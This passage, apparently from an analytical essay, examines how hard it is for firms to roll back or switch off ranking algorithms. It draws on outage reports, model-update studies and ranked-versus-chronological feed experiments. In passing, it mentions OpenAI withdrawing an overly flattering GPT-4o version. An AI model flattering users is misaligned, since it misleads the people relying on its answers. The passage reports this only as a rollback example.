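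Real users adapt, sometimes within minutes. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by writing prompts for an image generator. People who used DALL-E 3 got closer to the picture than people who used DALL-E 2, but 49% of the improvement came from how they changed their prompts to suit the better model. They had at most 25 minutes. Habits formed that quickly might change back just as quickly, although the experiment did not test a return to the older model.

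Other habits last longer, including how readily people click on ads. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how this changes among users of Google's search engine. According to *Focus on the Long-Term*, the paper it summarises, the change depends on the quality of the ads people have already seen. A search engine that showed poor ads for several months and then restored its old model would have to win back users who had learned to ignore its ads. In an experiment on X, switching on the ranked feed had effects that switching it off did not reverse.

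Sellers and creators may adapt more thoroughly than users, because their income depends on the ranking. If the new model favours products with long descriptions, sellers will write long descriptions. If the firm then restores the old model, it will be ranking pages unlike any in its training data.

### Cases that only the newer model gets right

Even if nothing else has changed, the old model will fail on some cases that the new one handled correctly. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) calls a case a "negative flip" if an update turns a right answer into a wrong one, and a "positive flip" if it does the reverse. A rollback reverses both kinds of flip.

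Updating a model can improve many of its answers and worsen many others, even when the average score hardly changes. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to successive versions of two small language models, asking each question ten times to separate real changes from random variation.

| Update | Change in average accuracy | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
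|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | +1.6 points | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | +2.8 points | 15.3% | 12.7% |

A firm that rolled back from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 would therefore correct about a tenth of the answers and make another tenth wrong. The effect would vary by customer, since Llama 3.1 was worse than its predecessor at physics but better at law, economics and psychology. The evidence is weaker for Qwen, because when Cacioli shuffled the version labels at random, the shuffled data sometimes showed as many deteriorations as the real update. All four models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and the rates for larger models could be quite different.

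A firm might try to roll back only the requests that the new model is likely to get wrong, but it would need a way to identify them. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied six pairs of models for signs that could predict negative flips, where the new model gets wrong what the old one got right. They tested signs such as low confidence in the new model's answer, and no single sign worked for every task and every update.

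Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. On one programming test, this repaired 29% of the negative flips caused by an update to Google's Gemma and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. On a different programming test, it repaired 31% of the flips caused by an update to Llama but did not clearly improve overall results, because the old model got some requests wrong that the new one would have got right. They chose the warning signs after seeing the results, so a firm that had to choose in advance would probably do worse.

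Customers also build on what the new model can do. A customer who signed up in May because the new version could read Welsh invoices would see a rollback in June as the loss of that feature.

### When rollback works

The ML Test Score, a checklist by Breck and colleagues, gives a team half a point for testing its rollback procedure by hand and recording the result, and a full point for testing it automatically and repeatedly. Passing shows that the old file still loads and runs. Other items cover some of the remaining problems, including stale models, skewed features and data sources that change without warning. The final score is the lowest of the four section scores, so a team cannot make up for poor monitoring with good infrastructure. None of the 28 tests checks whether users have adapted. When the checklist came out in 2017, no test was used by more than 80% of the Google teams surveyed.

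A rollback is most likely to restore the old behaviour soon after the change. If the shop installs a faulty model on Tuesday night and withdraws it on Wednesday morning, its features still mean the same thing, its sellers have not rewritten anything, and its engineers can delete one night of misleading clicks from the training data. OpenAI was in a similar position in 2025, when it withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o within days. After several months, a firm also needs the old prompts, training data and programs for calculating features, and it must consider other systems that have adjusted to the new model's output.

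The time since an old model was last used matters less if nobody changes their behaviour in response to the model. A postal service that uses a model to read handwritten postcodes could probably restore last year's version without trouble, since people do not change their handwriting to suit the model.

Even an imperfect rollback may be worth doing. If the June model is promoting dangerous kettles, the shop is better off with March's ranking and some wrong delivery times. But if the shop assumes that restoring March's model will also restore March's sales, the rollback may cost more than expected. That makes it harder to afford, and so harder to carry out in practice.

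The shop could get a better estimate of a rollback's effects by moving a small random sample of customers from the new model back to the old one for a few weeks. This would tell it more than a holdout group that had stayed on the old model since March, which would show how well that model ranks June's products but not how customers react after forming habits around the new ranking. Neither group would show how sellers respond to a full rollback, because sellers would keep writing their descriptions for the ranking that most customers still see.

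## Dependencies between systems and the failure of off switches

One premise of the argument from dependence is that other systems rely on the one the firm wants to switch off. This is true of the online shop, whose advertising system, stock system and newsletter all use the ranking's scores. Whether the shop can still switch the ranking off depends on what breaks when the scores stop and how long the shop needs to repair it.

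### How models become entangled

Sculley and colleagues summarise one problem as "changing anything changes everything". A model weighs its inputs against each other, so if one changes or disappears, retraining gives the rest different weights.

Suppose the shop's ranking used only two features, last week's clicks and last week's sales, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = 0.7 × clicks + 0.3 × sales.

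A new kettle with many clicks (0.8) and few sales (0.1) scores 0.59, just ahead of an established kettle (0.5 for clicks and 0.6 for sales), which scores 0.53. The shop then discovers that its click records are faulty and removes them. The retrained model uses only sales, with a weight of 0.9, so the established kettle now scores 0.54 and the new one 0.09. By removing the faulty records, the shop has also unintentionally stopped promoting new products.

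If the shop sets the clicks to zero without retraining, the scores fall to 0.18 and 0.03. An advertising system that bids only on products scoring above 0.5 would then stop bidding on either kettle. Sculley and colleagues warn that a manually set threshold may become invalid after a model changes.

Models can also end up correcting each other's errors. Suppose a team at the shop wants a separate ranking for hotels, so it trains a small model to adjust the main ranking's scores. The main ranking overrates kettles with many photographs by 0.1, so the hotel model learns to subtract 0.1 from them. When the main team fixes the error, the hotel ranking starts to underrate the same kettles. Sculley and colleagues call this a "correction cascade". With several layers, a firm can reach a deadlock in which improving any one model makes the whole system worse. If the shop replaced the main ranking with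 its bestseller list, the hotel model would have no scores to adjust, and the hotel page would fail.

Undeclared consumers, such as the newsletter that draws on the ranking's log, appear because people with a deadline use whatever data is easiest to get. They can also influence the model. When readers click on products in the newsletter, the ranking counts the clicks and moves those products further up the page. Switching off the ranking would stop those clicks and so change the data for the next model.

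Sculley and colleagues write from experience and do not measure how often these problems occur. They are mainly concerned with firms that want to improve a model without damaging something else, whereas a firm that wants to stop a harmful model can accept worse results for a while. Entanglement makes those results hard to predict, but the shop can still cut off the scores in a second.

### Why fallbacks decay

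A working fallback limits the damage, but a fallback that nobody uses tends to stop working, because the software around it keeps changing and nobody notices when a change breaks it. Suppose the shop's fallback bestseller list has a 3% chance of breaking each month. After two years, the chance that it still works is 0.97²⁴, or about 48%. If the shop tested the list every month and repaired any fault, the chance of finding it broken would never exceed 3%.

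Sculley and colleagues give an example of such a break. A firm introduces new product numbers but leaves the old ones in its database, and a model keeps using them. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers. The firm would find out that day if its main ranking used them, but if only the bestseller list did, it might not find out until it needed the list. Unused code can also do harm if it is activated by accident, as happened with Power Peg at Knight Capital.

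Some fallbacks work in tests but can't handle full traffic. The shop might keep its list on two servers that can each handle 200 searches a second, which is plenty for testing. If the shop sent all its searches to the list on a December evening, at 3,000 a second, the servers would fail almost immediately.

Much larger firms have had trouble moving traffic onto spare capacity. In August 2026, maintenance on fibre-optic cables reduced capacity between some of Google's data centres in Oregon. According to Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2026), the automatic system that should have rerouted the traffic did not work properly, and many services were slow or unavailable for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In November, a hidden defect made some of Microsoft's email servers stop responding under heavy load. Microsoft (2026) explains that maintenance had reduced capacity just as traffic from Teams, its chat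 and meetings service, moved to the same servers and North American use peaked. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026) reports that most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, lost access to their mailboxes and the disruption lasted nearly 24 hours. Microsoft had started installing the faulty software more than three months earlier without seeing any problem. Neither company was trying to switch off an algorithm, but a reversion carries a similar risk because it also moves a full load onto equipment that may never have carried one.

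A fallback also needs people who know how to use it. If the shop's last resort is to arrange the pages by hand, but the only employee who ever did so left last year, someone else will have to learn during the emergency. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects other firms' websites, found that only a handful of its staff had emergency access to its systems. Some of its best engineering practices had been unwritten and known only to senior engineers.

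### A model that took websites down with it

One of Cloudflare's machine-learning models estimates whether each request to a website comes from a person or a bot. It relies on a file listing its features, which Cloudflare rebuilds every few minutes to keep up with new bots. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions caused some versions of the file to list features more than once (Cloudflare, 2025). The model used about 60 features and the bot-detection software could accept up to 200, but the faulty file exceeded that limit. The software crashed, along with the program that passes requests on to websites, and visitors got error pages.

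Customers started to see errors at 11:28 UTC, and an automated test detected them three minutes later. But only part of the database had the new permissions, so Cloudflare produced both good and bad files, and its network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when the company's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, went down by coincidence. They did not settle on restoring an older file until 13:37, more than two hours after the errors began. They finished testing one at 14:24, and within six minutes it was in place worldwide and most traffic was flowing.

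An older version of Cloudflare's software kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites with rules to block bots turned away many real people. The shop could make a similar mistake if it switched off its ranking and sent the stock system a score of zero for every product. The stock system might then stop ordering kettles.

Many customers could not change their Cloudflare settings during the outage because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's bot test, which was also down. After Cloudflare restored the file, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the customer dashboard until about 15:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

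The websites did not need the bot model. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), its plan for preventing further outages, explains that the software could have let traffic through with a default classification. At worst, Cloudflare would have lost the latest adjustments to its bot detection. The outage was severe because of how Cloudflare had connected the two programs.

A YouTube failure on 17 February 2026 was closer to an unplanned halt of a ranking system. A fault in the recommendation system stopped videos from appearing on the homepage and in YouTube's apps. Reuters' *YouTube restores service after brief streaming disruption* (2026) puts the peak at more than 320,000 user reports in the US, and YouTube fixed the fault the same evening. FOX 13 News' *Is YouTube, YouTubeTV down?* (2026) notes that some people could still watch videos through their subscriptions. So at least some videos were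 still available, but the homepage had nothing to show in place of the recommendations. A plain list of new videos from each user's subscriptions might have kept the homepage usable for many people.

### A kill switch that caused an outage

Less than three weeks after the bot-detection failure, Cloudflare caused another outage by using a kill switch. According to Cloudflare (2025), its engineers were changing its systems to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal testing tool could not handle the change and was not needed at the time, so on 5 December the engineers switched it off.

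They had used this kill switch several times before, and they followed the written procedure. But they had never used it on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but another part of the program then looked for the rule's results, found none and returned an error. The bug had been in the code for years.

The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network within a minute. It affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Engineers declared an incident at 08:50 and reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic was back to normal a minute later. *Code Orange* adds that in both outages, security controls kept staff from reaching the tools they needed, and some internal systems they relied on were also down.

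### An off switch that worked, and a restart that didn't

Google Cloud uses a program called Service Control to check whether each request from a customer's software has permission and is within the customer's quota. In May 2025 Google added a new quota check, with a "red button" to turn it off. On 12 June, a policy with blank fields reached every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed repeatedly. Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces Google's full report of the incident on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

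Google's engineers began investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The red button was ready to use after about 25 minutes and in effect everywhere within 40. Even with a switch built in advance, the engineers needed about half an hour after finding the cause to finish the switch-off.

In some large regions, many copies of Service Control then restarted together and overloaded the database that held the policies. This kind of overload can prolong an outage. Suppose 20,000 copies each send a request at the same moment to a database that can answer 1,000 a second, and any copy that gets no answer within five seconds sends a new request. After five seconds, the database has answered 5,000 requests, and the other 15,000 copies have sent new ones. If it works through its queue in order, it spends the next 15 seconds on the 15,000 expired requests. By then the newer requests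 have expired too, so the database never catches up, even though it is working at full speed.

The usual solution is for each copy to wait a random time before trying again, and to wait longer after each failure. Service Control did not do this. Google's engineers had to limit the number of restarts and send some traffic to other databases. The worst-affected region, in the central US, took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. In a shorter early report, Google (2025) said the whole incident lasted three hours and the other regions recovered within two.

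### Slow and damaging, but possible

Stopping a faulty program does not undo what it has already done. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a clean-up task, part of *Code Orange*, that should have removed only the internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. A coding mistake made the task select all the addresses Cloudflare handled for customers. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, but by then it had withdrawn about 1,100 blocks of addresses, a quarter of the total, making customers' services on them unreachable. Some customers could restore their own blocks through the dashboard. About 300 blocks had also lost their settings, and Cloudflare needed more than four hours after stopping the task to restore them all.

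| Incident | How engineers stopped the fault | Time to stop it | Time to full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | Prepared off switch | 40 minutes | About 3 hours |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Older feature file | 3 hours | 5 hours 38 minutes |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | Reversal of the kill switch | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Cloudflare, 20 February 2026 | Manual end to the task | 50 minutes | 5 hours 7 minutes |

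In all four cases, engineers stopped the fault on the same day, although dependencies made the outages longer and more damaging. Other systems do depend on the one a firm wants to stop, but this makes switching it off more damaging, and sometimes slower, rather than impossible.

These delays could still be too long for some firms. Google's delay of 40 minutes would be a poor result for a trading firm, given how much Knight Capital lost in 45 minutes. A firm also comes much closer to having no way to switch a system off if the off switch depends on the system that has failed. Cloudflare customers who could not log in were still entitled to change their settings, but for a while many of them had no way to do so.

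These four outages are a small and unrepresentative sample. Companies write post-mortems about outages, not about the many times a switch worked, so these cases probably overstate how often switches fail. All four were also emergencies. A firm withdrawing a profitable ranking system by choice would have weeks to look for its dependencies, but less reason to hurry.

### Remedies and what they cost

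The shop could make its ranking easier to switch off by separating it from other systems. Sculley and colleagues suggest restricting access to a model's output, which would have forced the newsletter team to ask first. They also suggest giving other systems a fixed copy of a changing input. If the stock system used a weekly copy of the scores, the shop could switch off the ranking for several days before stock orders suffered. But the copy goes out of date, and somebody has to maintain it.

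Cloudflare has since changed its software to keep using the last good file when it cannot read a new one. If there is no good file, each service either lets traffic through or blocks it, depending on which would do less harm. Letting traffic through keeps websites running but admits more bots. Cloudflare also runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. It installs updates for its free customers first, so they bear more of the risk.

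Cloudflare now releases most changes to its settings gradually too, with automatic rollback. This would probably have confined the error of 5 December to a small share of traffic. But if a gradual kill switch takes 20 minutes to reach every server, the fault continues on the last one for 20 minutes. *Code Orange* describes near-instant changes as useful but "rarely necessary", which may be right for Cloudflare but would be wrong for a trading firm. The shop could use a gradual switch for planned withdrawals and a fast one for emergencies, as long as it tests both.

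Rehearsals can reveal dependencies that nobody has written down. In April 2026, more than 200 Cloudflare staff practised their emergency procedures, including backup ways into 18 important services. The shop's ranking brings in £60,000 a week more than the bestseller list would, so switching to the list for an hour's rehearsal would cost about £360 in sales, and less on a quiet morning.

A rehearsal can also cause an outage. In November 2026, services at a backup site run by Workday, which provides payroll and personnel software, unexpectedly wrote to its live databases. Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, found no public report from Workday but lists press coverage that attributes the outage to a backup test. Phillips (2026), in *Workday outage means employees across thousands of businesses can't access accounts*, reports that the outage affected about 11,500 businesses. The shop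 should therefore first rehearse with a small part of its traffic and make sure the fallback cannot alter live data.

The shop should also restart the ranking in stages, so that a rush of requests does not overload it. It could return 5% of customers to the ranking, then 20%, and continue only if the servers can handle the load. Google similarly brought traffic back in stages in Oregon in August 2026, after restoring the network's capacity. The drawback is that some customers stay on the plainer list for longer.

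The best way to keep a fallback working is to use it all the time. If the shop always showed the bestseller list to 1% of its customers, it would lose about £600 a week in sales, but its engineers would soon notice if the list broke. Those customers could also be the holdout group for measuring the ranking's incremental revenue. But serving 1% of customers does not prove that the list can handle all of them, so the shop would still need enough servers and an occasional test at full load.

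Adding a one-hour rehearsal every month would bring the lost sales to about £35,500 a year, less than 0.1% of the £52 million the shop takes through its ranked pages. The extra servers and the engineers' time would probably cost more.

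## Experiments that replaced ranked feeds with chronological ones

A social network that switches off its ranked feed usually falls back on a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. A ranked feed orders posts by an algorithm's predictions about the user, and often adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter (now X) have compared the two on real users, so there is more evidence about this fallback than about most others.

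The experiments randomly assign users to a ranked or chronological feed, so the groups start out alike. Any later difference too large to be chance must come from the feed. Most of the experiments measure engagement, such as time spent, likes and comments.

The chronological feeds are seldom completely unranked. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven platforms. Staff from several of them said their companies kept some users on chronological feeds long-term, usually with filters against poor content and rules to keep the posts varied. These users spent substantially less time on the service than users on ranked feeds and were less likely to keep coming back, and the gap lasted for months or years. A firm that gave up ranking would probably keep its filters too, so this comparison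 is a fair test of what it would lose.

### Facebook's internal tests

Facebook tried removing ranking at least twice, and leaked documents made the results public in 2021. The report on the first test, from 2014, was called "Feed ranking is good". According to ETCentric's *Automated News Feed May Be Good for Facebook and Users* (2021), a summary of Washington Post reporting, users without ranked feeds spent less time in their feeds, posted and interacted less, and logged in less often.

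Kantrowitz (2021) revealed the second test in *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment*, which Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* quotes at length. In February 2018, a Facebook researcher almost completely removed ranking for 0.05% of users, or about a million people given Facebook's size at the time. Engagement dropped significantly. People hid 50% more posts, which suggests they liked less of what they saw. They also saw twice as many posts from public pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented there. Facebook normally showed few of these posts because users complained about them.

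Revenue still rose, because people scrolled further to find something interesting and saw more advertisements. Techdirt notes that frustrated users might eventually leave, which would reverse the gain.

Suppose a user visits Facebook ten times a week, scrolls past 50 posts each time and sees an advertisement after every ten posts, which makes 50 advertisements a week. Without ranking, the user scrolls past 60 posts per visit and sees 60 advertisements a week, but becomes a little more annoyed and visits 2% less often each week. After nine weeks, the user is back to 50 advertisements a week (60 × 0.98⁹), and from then on Facebook earns less than it would have with ranking. A two-week test would end well before that point, so it would show the early gain and miss the later loss.

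Cunningham and colleagues cite a Facebook document from 2018 that may describe the same test. According to the document, time spent had fallen 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. People could have scrolled further and still spent less time overall if they visited less often or read fewer of the posts.

Another Facebook experiment shows that short tests can be misleading. The company removed several quality measures, including its clickbait penalty, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, the group was seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users. After two years, Cunningham and colleagues report, the group was less active. The extra revenue in February 2018 is therefore weak evidence that Facebook could have made more money without ranking.

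Facebook has accepted some loss of engagement across its whole service. Fortune (2018) reported that changes to the feed had cut time spent by roughly 5%, and that executives told investors this would not reduce advertising revenue. But the feed was still ranked after those changes.

### Three months around the 2020 US election

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran a longer experiment with outside academics around the 2020 US election. The researchers randomly assigned consenting users to the normal ranked feed or a chronological one for three months (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*). Meta recruited these users through invitations at the top of their feeds (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). The researchers asked participants to complete five surveys and to allow tracking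 of their use of other apps and websites.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, people with the chronological feed spent an average of 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the three months.

Iyer gives a much larger figure, 73% less time per day, which appears to be a mistake. In the same primer's entry on a companion experiment, 73% is how much more time participants with unchanged feeds spent on Facebook than the average American user. If the chronological group spent 20% less time than those participants, it still spent nearly 40% more than average (1.73 × 0.8 ≈ 1.38). The volunteers were unusually heavy users, and occasional visitors might react differently. The researchers weighted the results to resemble the wider population, but weighting can correct only for differences they had measured, such as how many days a person was active.

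Some of the lost time went to competitors. The chronological group spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube, according to Iyer. That was 2.19 extra hours on TikTok and 5.63 on YouTube over the whole study, or about 1.5 and 4 minutes a day.

On Facebook, the chronological feed also increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and reduced uncivil content by almost half. Cunningham and colleagues point out that Facebook's ranking included measures of quality as well as predicted engagement. A firm that removes the ranking may therefore lose some of its protection against misinformation.

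The size of that increase in untrustworthy content may not be typical. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, so the experiment partly compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that was stricter than usual. In a normal period, the difference might be smaller or even reversed.

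The chronological feed did not significantly change people's political knowledge, their views on issues or how much they disliked the other party. David Lazer, who worked on the research, told Fortune (2023) that people look for content that matches their views and that the algorithms make this easier. Three months may also have been too short to change people's minds. If Meta had adopted the chronological feed to reduce polarisation, it would have lost a fifth of the time people spent on Facebook without measurably reducing polarisation in those three months.

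### Twitter's holdout group

When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users worldwide on a chronological feed for years. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared this holdout group with another 4% of users, who had ranking unless they turned it off. The two groups had about 11.6 million and 46.5 million accounts, according to The Conversation. Nearly 2 million accounts in the holdout group were active on a given day, so Twitter had a fallback that worked daily at that scale.

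Cunningham and colleagues report that the holdout group had about 38% fewer impressions (appearances of a tweet on a user's screen) per day than users with ranking. Their time on Twitter may have fallen by less, since a person who reads 62 tweets carefully may take as long as one who glances at 100. If the figure covers only people who still used Twitter, it leaves out anyone who quit because their feed wasn't ranked.

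Removing ranking made people scroll past more posts at Facebook, but holdout users at Twitter saw fewer. One possible reason is that a chronological feed of followed accounts has nothing new to show once a user reaches the last tweet from the day before, whereas a ranked feed can keep adding tweets from strangers. At Facebook, friends' comments on public pages supplied many extra posts even without ranking.

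*Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter* (Bandy and Lazovich, 2023) compared how much borderline abuse the two groups saw. According to Cunningham and colleagues, such tweets' share of impressions was about 8% higher in the holdout group, which had the chronological feed. But these users saw about 38% fewer tweets overall, so their total daily exposure to such tweets was roughly a third lower (0.62 × 1.08 ≈ 0.67).

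Huszár and colleagues studied which politicians gained an audience from Twitter's ranking. In Canada, tweets by Conservative legislators reached 167% more people with ranked feeds than with chronological ones, after adjusting for the size of the groups. Tweets by Liberаl legislators reached 43% more. Every major party gained some audience, and the main right-wing party gained more than the main left-wing one in six of the seven countries studied. If Twitter had switched off ranking, many politicians would have lost some of their audience and might have pressed the company to restore ranking.

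Members of the holdout group had never left the old system, so they had no habits built around the newer one and had not chosen whom to follow from its suggestions. They are therefore a poor guide to how other users would react to losing ranking.

### Switching in both directions at X

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested the effects of switching ranking on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked tab and a chronological one, so the researchers could run the experiment without the company's help. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and asked which tab they normally used. They paid each person to stay on a randomly assigned tab for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study.

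Before the experiment, 76% of the participants used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers assigned about half of each group to the other feed and compared them with those in the same group who stayed on their original feed.

The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A rise of 0.14 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 56th percentile.

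| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Following conservative accounts | +0.17 | +0.01 (not significant) |

The political questions covered policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Neither switch significantly affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

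The evidence that switching off the ranked feed fails to reverse the effects of switching it on is much stronger for political views than for engagement. The estimated effect of switching off on political views is close to zero and precise enough to rule out a full reversal. For engagement, the plausible range is an increase of 0.03 to 0.25 standard deviations after switching on and a change of −0.12 to +0.01 after switching off, so the two effects could be equal in size. The study also measured engagement by asking people about their use of X, which is less reliable than using the company's records.

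Gauthier and colleagues traced the political effect to the accounts people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. The ranked feed contained more posts from conservatives and political activists than the chronological feed did. It also contained fewer posts from news organisations (11%, compared with 27%). People who had ranking switched on started to follow some of the accounts it showed them. By the end, about 12% of them followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed.

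Those choices also change the chronological feed, which consists of posts from followed accounts. Suppose a user sees an activist's post in the ranked feed and follows the activist. If X switches off ranking a month later, the activist's posts still appear. The researchers found that the chronological feeds of people who had been given ranking would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had never switched.

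The list of followed accounts is stored data, like the clicks recorded under the shop's newer ranking that remained for the older one to use. X could remove more of the ranking's influence by deleting every follow that began with a recommendation, but users would lose accounts they had chosen and might now value.

The experiment tested switching ranking on and switching it off in different groups of people. Those who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and on average they were slightly older and better educated. Gauthier and colleagues found similar results after adjusting for such differences, but acknowledge that they couldn't measure all of them, such as people's desire for control. Some participants also ignored their instructions. Among those whose feeds the researchers could observe, 89% were on the assigned tab, so the effects with full compliance may be slightly larger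 than those reported.

The results also depend on what X was promoting in 2023. A different network, or X under different ranking rules, might influence people's politics in another direction or not at all.

### Changing the ranking instead of removing it

A firm with a harmful ranking could also change how it ranks posts rather than stop ranking them. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, 2024) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US election campaign. A browser extension moved posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to political opponents up or down the feed. Gauthier and colleagues note that this changed how people felt about the other party, while their own experiment and Meta's did not.

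*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested several alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, using a browser extension that recorded every minute whether a person was on each site. Together, the alternatives reduced time on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X. One alternative, Diverse Approval, instead reduced time on X and made no clear difference on the other two sites. A company's existing ranking evidently does not always keep people on its site the longest. Some replacements may cost a firm much less than a chronological feed would, but the firm would need to know what was wrong with its ranking to choose a better one.

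### From a few users to everyone

None of these experiments shows directly what would happen if a network switched everyone to a chronological feed, because nearly all other users kept their ranked feeds.

Let T(f, p) be the average time spent by a user with feed f when a share p of all users have the chronological feed. In a small experiment p is close to zero, so the experiment measures

T(chronological, 0) − T(ranked, 0).

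A firm that is thinking of switching everyone wants to know

T(chronological, 1) − T(ranked, 0).

This equals the experimental result plus T(chronological, 1) − T(chronological, 0), which is the effect on a user who already has a chronological feed when everyone else gets one too. An ordinary analysis treats this extra term as zero. Huszár and colleagues say they cannot assume this, because people in the holdout group see tweets that users with ranked feeds have shared.

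A small test can make the chronological feed look better than it would if everyone had it, because people in the test still see posts that their friends found through ranked feeds. Suppose ranking shows Ana a funny video from someone she doesn't follow, and she shares it. Her friend Ben then sees it in his chronological feed because he follows her. If the network switched off ranking for everyone, Ana might never find the video, and Ben would miss it too. Huszár and colleagues expect such effects to make the measured differences between the feeds too small.

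Small experiments can also understate how much usage would fall if everyone were switched, because people visit partly to see their friends' posts and reactions. Suppose a user who is switched alone spends 20% less time, and that the fall grows by 0.5 percentage points for every 1% by which friends cut back. In a small experiment, friends carry on as before, so the measured fall is 20%. If everyone switches, the total fall F satisfies F = 20% + 0.5F, so F is 40%. The 0.5 is an assumption that nobody has measured, but Facebook's 2014 report found that people without ranking posted and interacted less.

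Creators would also respond if a platform dropped ranking. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that the 2020 election study could not capture this, since ranking may change what people post. As a result, a small test could make a chronological feed look worse than it would after a full switch. In *More on experimental equilibrium effects*, a former employee of a social media company recalls an internal experiment that removed ranking for a few users for a few weeks. The former employee argues that its poor results were misleading, because creators on a ranked platform can publish large amounts of mediocre material and rely on the algorithm to pick out the best, while a user who loses ranking sees all of it.

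If nobody's feed were ranked, creators who posted too much might lose followers and become more selective. I am less sure of this than the former employee is, because a chronological feed also rewards frequent posting by putting each new post at the top, so some creators might post even more. Either change would probably take longer than a few weeks.

During the 2020 experiment, TikTok and YouTube went on recommending videos as usual, and they would do the same if Meta switched off its own ranking. A small test can therefore measure how attractive those rivals are to individual users, but not what happens when a group of friends gets bored and leaves together, or when creators follow their audience. If every network had to switch off ranking at the same time, for example because of a law, users would have less reason to leave any of them, and each firm could lose less than the experiments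 suggest.

A simulation can switch every user to a chronological feed without risking revenue. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) modelled how Italian Twitter users retweeted politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. The model first estimates which posts each user sees, taking into account what similar users retweeted, and then estimates which of those posts the user retweets. They fitted it to each month's data and then simulated replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one for a growing share of users.

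With everyone on the chronological feed, engagement fell modestly. In every month studied, users spread their retweets over more accounts, and the audiences of different politicians and outlets overlapped more. An experiment on scattered individuals could not have detected the greater overlap, because overlap is a property of the whole network. The model reproduced month-to-month changes in engagement fairly well, with a correlation of 0.86 between simulated and real values.

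Pisani and colleagues' simulation takes the number of posts by politicians and outlets from the historical record, so creators in the model behave exactly as they did under ranking. The model also has no rival service that users could switch to. The modest fall in engagement is therefore an estimate of how existing users would respond to the same supply of posts, and a real company's loss could be considerably larger or smaller.

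A social network could learn more by switching a whole country to a chronological feed for a year. Most people's friends would then switch with them, and local creators would have a reason to adapt. Creators with an international audience would still write mainly for ranked feeds, and a small country might not be typical of other countries. If the losses became too large, the company could turn ranking back on, but some users who had left for TikTok might not return.

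## How much revenue depends on ranking and recommendation

Most of the feed experiments measured time and clicks, but a firm deciding whether it can afford a reversion needs to know how much revenue it would lose. According to the best-known figures, recommendations produce 35% of Amazon's sales, 70% of viewing on YouTube and 80% of viewing on Netflix. These shares overstate what a firm would lose by switching its recommender off, because they include what people would have bought or watched anyway.

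An algorithm's attributed revenue is all the revenue that passes through it. At the online shop this is £1 million a week, but the incremental revenue, which the shop would not earn without the algorithm, is only £60,000 a week.

### Where the familiar shares come from

The usual source for the claim that 35% of Amazon purchases come from recommendations is McKinsey's *How retailers can keep up with consumers*, an October 2013 article on shopping trends. The article gives the figure in a single sentence, along with 75% for Netflix viewing, and provides no source or method for either.

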